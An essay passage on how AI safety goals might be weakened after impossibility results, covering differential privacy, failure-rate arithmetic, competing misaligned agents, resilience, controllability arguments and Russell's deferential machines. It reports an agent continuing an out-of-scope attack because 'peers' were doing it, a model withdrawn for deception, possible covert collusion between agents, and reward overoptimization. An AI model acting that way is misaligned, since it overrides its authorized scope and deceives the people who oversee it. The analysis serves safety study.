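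Suppose ε is 0.1, and an insurer who consults the database would have a 2 per cent chance of turning Anna down if she had kept her data out of it. If she takes part, that chance is at most 2.21 per cent, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. The same factor limits how much her taking part can raise the probability of anything else people might do with the answers, whatever they already know about her.

To achieve this for a question such as "how many people in the database smoke?", the database adds random noise to the true count. The noise has an average size of 1/ε, which is 10 here, and the probability of publishing a given figure falls by a factor of e^0.1 for each step away from the true count. One person's data changes the true count by at most 1, so it changes the probability of any published figure by at most that factor. An error of about 10 hardly matters if the true count is 20,000, but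 it would make the answer useless for a village of 30 people.

The guarantee does not stop Gross's height from leaking, and Dwork acknowledges that "a bad disclosure can still occur". If the database shows that smokers fall ill more often, an insurer may charge every smoker more, including those who refused to take part.

Protection also weakens for groups. For *c* people together the factor is e^(ε*c*), so for a family of five Anna's 2 per cent could become 3.3 per cent. For a hundred people the factor is about 22,000, which is no protection, but a database that hid facts about large groups would be useless. A hundred separate questions about one person, each answered with ε of 0.1, can add up to the same factor. To prevent this, the database must add a hundred times as much noise to each answer.

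Differential privacy assumes that whoever holds the raw data is trustworthy, so its guarantee does not cover an employee who copies the raw table. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork distinguishes the problem that differential privacy addresses from that of controlling who has access to information, where it goes and what people use it for.

### Five questions about a new goal

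Differential privacy is a useful comparison for anyone who weakens a requirement because of an impossibility theorem. These are the points on which I would compare them if I had only five:

1. Does meeting the new requirement put a limit on the old danger?
2. If an added assumption fails, will anyone notice, and what will they have lost?
3. Will training or an adversary seek out the cases that the new goal leaves out?
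4. Who bears the remaining risk, and has anyone told them?
5. Does the new goal still go by the old name?

Differential privacy puts a numerical limit on one part of the original danger, the harm that comes from contributing data. It doesn't limit harm from the statistics themselves. Some new goals limit none of the danger. For example, an agent that always halts can still do damage before it halts.

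When a network partition breaks Spanner's added assumption, users notice at once because they have to wait, and their account balances stay correct. Differential privacy fails less safely. If someone copies the raw data, or the supposedly random noise turns out to be predictable, the published figures still look normal, and any private information that strangers have read can't be made private again.

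An adversary gains little from searching for gaps in differential privacy, because its limit holds for every set of answers and every pair of neighbouring databases. A guarantee that holds only on average is much more fragile. Simple tests caught nearly all of Pérez-Acle's random programs but failed against programs written to defeat them. Training can have a similar effect without an adversary. Großmann cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which optimizing a model harder against an imperfect reward score first improved its answers, as judged by a better standard, and then made them worse.

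The people in a database bear most of the remaining risk, but the organization that runs it usually chooses ε. The organization can at least publish ε, and participants can ask about it. Gross is in a weaker position because nobody asked her for anything, and most people whom an AI system might harm are in the same position.

Dwork called the new goal "differential privacy", so readers can tell that it isn't simply privacy. A company that chose an ε of 10 and advertised its customers' data as "private" would be using the old word for a promise that allows a 22,000-fold increase in risk. Corrigibility also has its own name, which makes it harder to mistake for alignment.

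### A thousand failures in a billion actions

Developers who give up on a perfect guarantee often aim for a very low failure rate instead. Suppose an AI agent does something seriously wrong in one action out of a million. An office that uses it for a thousand actions a day would wait nearly three years, on average, for the first failure. But across a billion actions, the expected number of failures is

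10^9 × 10^−6 = 1,000.

If the failures are independent, the probability of getting through all billion actions without one is (1 − 10^−6)^(10^9), or about e^−1000, which is roughly 10^−434. To keep the probability of even one failure below 1 per cent, the agent would have to fail less than once in 100 billion actions. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 billion tests without a failure.

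The expected number of failures is 1,000 whether or not they are independent, but failures that aren't independent can cluster. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the agent has a hidden fault that makes it fail once in every thousand actions. The average rate is still one in a million, but there is a 99.9% chance of no failures and a 0.1% chance of about a million. Copies of one model share the same faults, so such clusters are a real possibility, and a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

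Whether 1,000 failures are acceptable depends on what each one does. A shop can correct 1,000 wrong refunds, but if any one of the failures could cause irreversible harm on a large scale, 1,000 is far too many.

A second safeguard can help a great deal. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of failures would reduce a thousand to about ten, provided it catches the serious ones as reliably as the rest. The calculation changes if there is an attacker, because someone who finds the one bad request in a million can send it as often as they like.

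Großmann gives two further reasons why rare failures may not stay rare. An AI that can copy itself may spread a fault, and competition may favour systems whose deviations help them persist or perform better. So a failure rate per action is of little use as a safety goal until researchers multiply it by the number of actions and explain why the rate should hold. Differential privacy tracks the total as part of its method, because each new answer uses up some of an overall privacy budget, ε.

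### Misaligned systems that keep each other in check

In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Abrahão, Witkowski and Zenil (2025) change the goal more boldly. They assume that full alignment is mathematically impossible for Turing-complete systems, which can carry out any computation. They propose promoting misalignment between agents so that no single system can dominate destructively. Agents with different aims would compete, and people would side with whichever were closest to human interests.

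The premise does not fully support the proposal. Undecidability and incompleteness, both among the paper's keywords, limit what one procedure can establish about all programs, but they do not make every program misaligned. Even if perfect alignment is out of reach, a slightly misaligned system may be much safer than a badly misaligned one, which would be a reason to reduce misalignment as far as possible.

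A better argument for the proposal needs no theorem. Suppose each of three agents has a 10 per cent chance of going along with a harmful plan, and any one of them could stop it by objecting. If their decisions are independent, all three go along one time in a thousand. If they all learned the same bad habit from the same training data, the chance is close to one in ten. The safety comes from the agents' independence, and Abrahão and colleagues are right that a variety of agents could provide some independence.

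Preventing any single system from dominating does not ensure that people are safe. Several agents could share an aim that harms people, or do great damage while fighting one another. Some evidence already suggests that agents do not automatically restrain each other. Großmann quotes an agent involved in the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent had noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". These agents had much in common, so this is weak evidence about a deliberately varied population, but it does show that designers would have to create independence and check for it.

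People would also need to know which agents were closest to their interests, and behaviour may not reveal that, because an agent that benefits from human support has a reason to seem closer than it is. If two agents secretly began to cooperate, or one gained a decisive lead, people might not find out until it was too late to restore the balance. Everyone would bear that risk, including people who never used any of the systems.

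The abstract says the agents would be misaligned, but the title still uses the phrase "solution to the AI alignment problem". I would call the proposal a possible extra safeguard.

 

### Großmann's case against alignment as the goal

Großmann argued in November 2026 that alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient, and that society should put more effort into resilience. The argument has three parts, and success at one level does not guarantee success at the next.

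The first part is that alignment has no fixed target. People's values conflict and change, and AI systems may change them too, an effect Großmann calls "performative target shift". For example, if millions of people talk to AI systems every day, they may gradually accept more independence in those systems. A system could then satisfy the public's values partly because it had shaped them.

Judging a system by its consequences is no easier. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The AI's makers would have been pleased. But if Transformers later caused great harm, anyone judging the AI only by its results would have to say it had been misaligned all along.

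One reply, from Gabriel and Keeling, is to align AI with principles produced by a fair process, so nobody has to find the one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but objects that someone must still define a fair process. The same is true of courts and elections, which people manage to improve without a final definition of fairness.

The second part draws on theorems about verification and evidence that monitoring and training fail. Großmann uses "not solvable" to mean that nobody can generally guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions. Großmann accepts that narrow problems may be solvable, so the title is stronger than the argument. The paper also discusses Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to produce quantitative guarantees by combining a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. The objection is that such a guarantee depends on the specification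 and the model of the world. This is true of every engineering guarantee, and the practical question is how wrong the model can be before the guarantee fails.

The third part, that the whole might not be aligned even if each system were, does not depend on impossibility theorems. Großmann describes work on predictive policing in which sending more police to an area leads them to record more crime there, which leads the software to send still more police. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. In other studies, groups of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

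This part is a persuasive warning against relying on alignment alone. It gives no reason to think alignment is unnecessary, and Großmann agrees that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures.

Resilience, the alternative, includes monitoring AI's effects on society, repairing damage quickly, and keeping those who deploy agents identifiable and accountable. It deals well with who bears the risk, since Großmann explicitly asks how benefits and harms are distributed. It also suits harms that people can see and reverse. For example, if agents flood a public consultation with comments, officials and developers can notice and change the rules.

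Planning to recover from mistakes is much less suited to a disaster that leaves nobody to make repairs. Großmann anticipates the objection that alignment is meant for catastrophes and replies that people cannot always identify catastrophic risks in advance. But that difficulty also makes recovery harder to rely on. A society that plans to learn from its mistakes still needs some way to prevent the ones it could not survive.

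### Giving up too much

People can also give up an achievable goal because a stronger one is impossible. If statisticians had concluded from Dwork's theorem that privacy was hopeless, they might have published their data without protection, or stopped publishing statistics. Differential privacy exists because they looked for an option between those two.

Even some of the most pessimistic people in AI safety want far less than a guarantee. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one crucial engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not require provable alignment, or certainty that the AI would not kill everyone. He also denied that alignment was impossible in principle, and guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six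 months.

He fears that researchers will not find the methods in time, and that they cannot learn by trial and error if the first serious failure kills everyone. A proof that nobody can reach 100 per cent certainty does not affect this fear, and neither would refuting the proof, because he is asking for a chance of success far below that.

A weaker goal can be well worth pursuing even if it would be unacceptable as a final standard. Yudkowsky offers a horrifying figure, a 50 per cent chance of killing a billion people, to show how far he thinks current methods fall short.

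### Impossibility as a reason not to build

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the limits and argue that people should not build the most powerful systems. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and that nobody has shown they can control artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, a summary by Yampolskiy, von Wendt and Ellen, goes further and states that no safe design for superintelligence exists.

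One of the arguments is a paradox. An AI given the order "Disobey!" fails to follow it whether it obeys or disobeys, so no AI can follow every order. This is correct, but the requirement can exclude self-contradictory orders without losing anything needed for safety. A person who can always stop the machine still has control even if the machine can't follow such an order.

Yampolskiy and colleagues have a more serious argument about the other extreme, in which people leave the decisions to an AI that knows better. The AI may then act on the things people would want after a long process of improvement, and present people might hate those things. They say that each design between the two extremes trades control against safety and guarantees neither. A critic replying to the post objects that they don't support the claim that nothing in between can work. The lack of a guarantee does not show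 that every design fails. Yampolskiy's paper itself includes the warning that an impossibility claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample is enough to refute it.

*Why They Disagree*, a 2025 analysis of arguments about AI risk, sets out the premises of another version of the argument, which Yampolskiy gave in an interview. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance.

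The last premise is the strongest. Requiring "no bugs" is too strict, since most bugs are harmless and a system needs to be free only of the disastrous ones. The comparison with perpetual motion also depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through a century without one is only 37 per cent, and disaster is certain in the long run. If it is 1 per cent in the first year and then halves every year, the total never reaches 2 per cent. The yearly risk might fall as people and AI systems find faults, or rise as the systems become more capable and rewrite themselves. Physics rules out perpetual motion, but it does not determine whether this risk will rise or fall.

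Remmelt Ellen's argument in *The Control Problem* is evolutionary and draws on the work of Forrest Landry. Machines need different conditions from people. Making computer chips takes extreme heat, for instance, and the chips run best in the cold. Ellen argues that a self-sufficient population of machines would have countless side effects on its surroundings, and that the effects that helped the machines persist and multiply would accumulate. In Ellen's view, no control system could track and correct most of these effects, so the planet would eventually become suited to machines and lethal to people, whatever goals the machines started with.

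One commenter found this a valuable way to think about the danger but denied that the outcome was logically necessary, because machines could use the rest of the solar system or live in some kind of symbiosis with biological life. The commenter thought that presenting a plausible scenario as inevitable weakened the argument.

Much depends on how many effects a control system has to track. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable without following every molecule of air, because only the temperature matters and a sensor can measure it. Ellen worries about effects that nobody thought to measure. To turn this worry into a theorem, someone would have to show that some lethal effects must go undetected by every possible set of sensors until it is too late.

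### Would a proof stop anyone?

The LessWrong post *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* asks what would have happened if Manhattan Project physicists had calculated that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They would have had to stop, and governments would have had a clear reason to guard the world's uranium. The post suggests a prize of perhaps 10 million dollars for a proof that alignment is impossible, and its author agreed in the discussion that a proof that it is possible should also win.

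Several replies doubt that a proof would have this effect. A result like the undecidability of the halting problem would show that nobody can verify every AI, but people need only one aligned AI. A developer who was 99.9 per cent sure that a system was safe might go ahead anyway. A company could also dispute the proof's assumptions. One commenter imagined a chief executive telling a senator that the proof did not apply to the company's product. The author answered that a proof would still change the public debate, because a politician could ask why a company was building something that nobody could ever guarantee was under control.

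The case for stopping does not need an impossibility proof. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue on behalf of MIRI that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. If this is right, it justifies a halt until the methods improve, whereas a true impossibility result would justify a permanent ban. Someone who defends a temporary halt by claiming permanent impossibility may lose an argument that was sound without that claim, because critics can reply that the theorem has an exception.

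Yampolskiy and colleagues call for more effort and funding for safety research despite the limits, pointing out that mathematicians carried on after Gödel. They would also consider moratoriums and partial bans. They think AI may never be 100 per cent safe, but that people can make it safer in proportion to the work they put in. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that no safe design exists, unless "safe" there means perfectly safe.

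### Stuart Russell and the word "alignment"

In autumn 2026, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said in an interview published in The Information as *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

Russell's claim was narrower than the headline. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the interview, he said it is impossible to build machines that are perfectly aligned with people and know exactly what people want. He said he first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it, because people take it to mean a one-off process after which they can leave the system to run by itself.

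He objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. This works for a robot that can only move around a laboratory. But a powerful system in the real world can do harm by pursuing a badly specified objective, much as King Midas's wish turned everything he touched to gold, including his food and his family.

Russell's alternative is a machine that is uncertain about the true objective and therefore defers to people. Suppose a household robot might throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that this is worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the robot asks first and she always answers correctly, it throws the papers out only when she wants it to, which is worth 6 on average. Asking is still better if she gives the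 wrong answer less than 40 per cent of the time. But if the robot were certain that she wanted the papers gone, it would gain nothing by asking.

This goal covers much of the old danger, because a machine that asks can have the wrong objective without acting on it. But it adds the assumption that the machine stays uncertain for as long as it might be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's warning applies because a machine with a mistaken model of people can become confident in the wrong answer, after which it has no reason to ask.

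In the October interview, Russell also criticized a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development and called instead for mandatory state certification before release, as for airliners. In January he had told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (*Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, 2026) that AGI should come only once it is clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. Companies would have to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people.

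He added that "safe" is hard to define exactly for AI but fairly easy to define for an aircraft. A regulator would have to settle that definition before issuing certificates. If it demanded proof of perfect safety, no company could comply, and certification would amount to a ban. If it accepted a failure rate, it would have to say how many actions the rate covered, how much harm each failure could do, and who had agreed to bear that harm.
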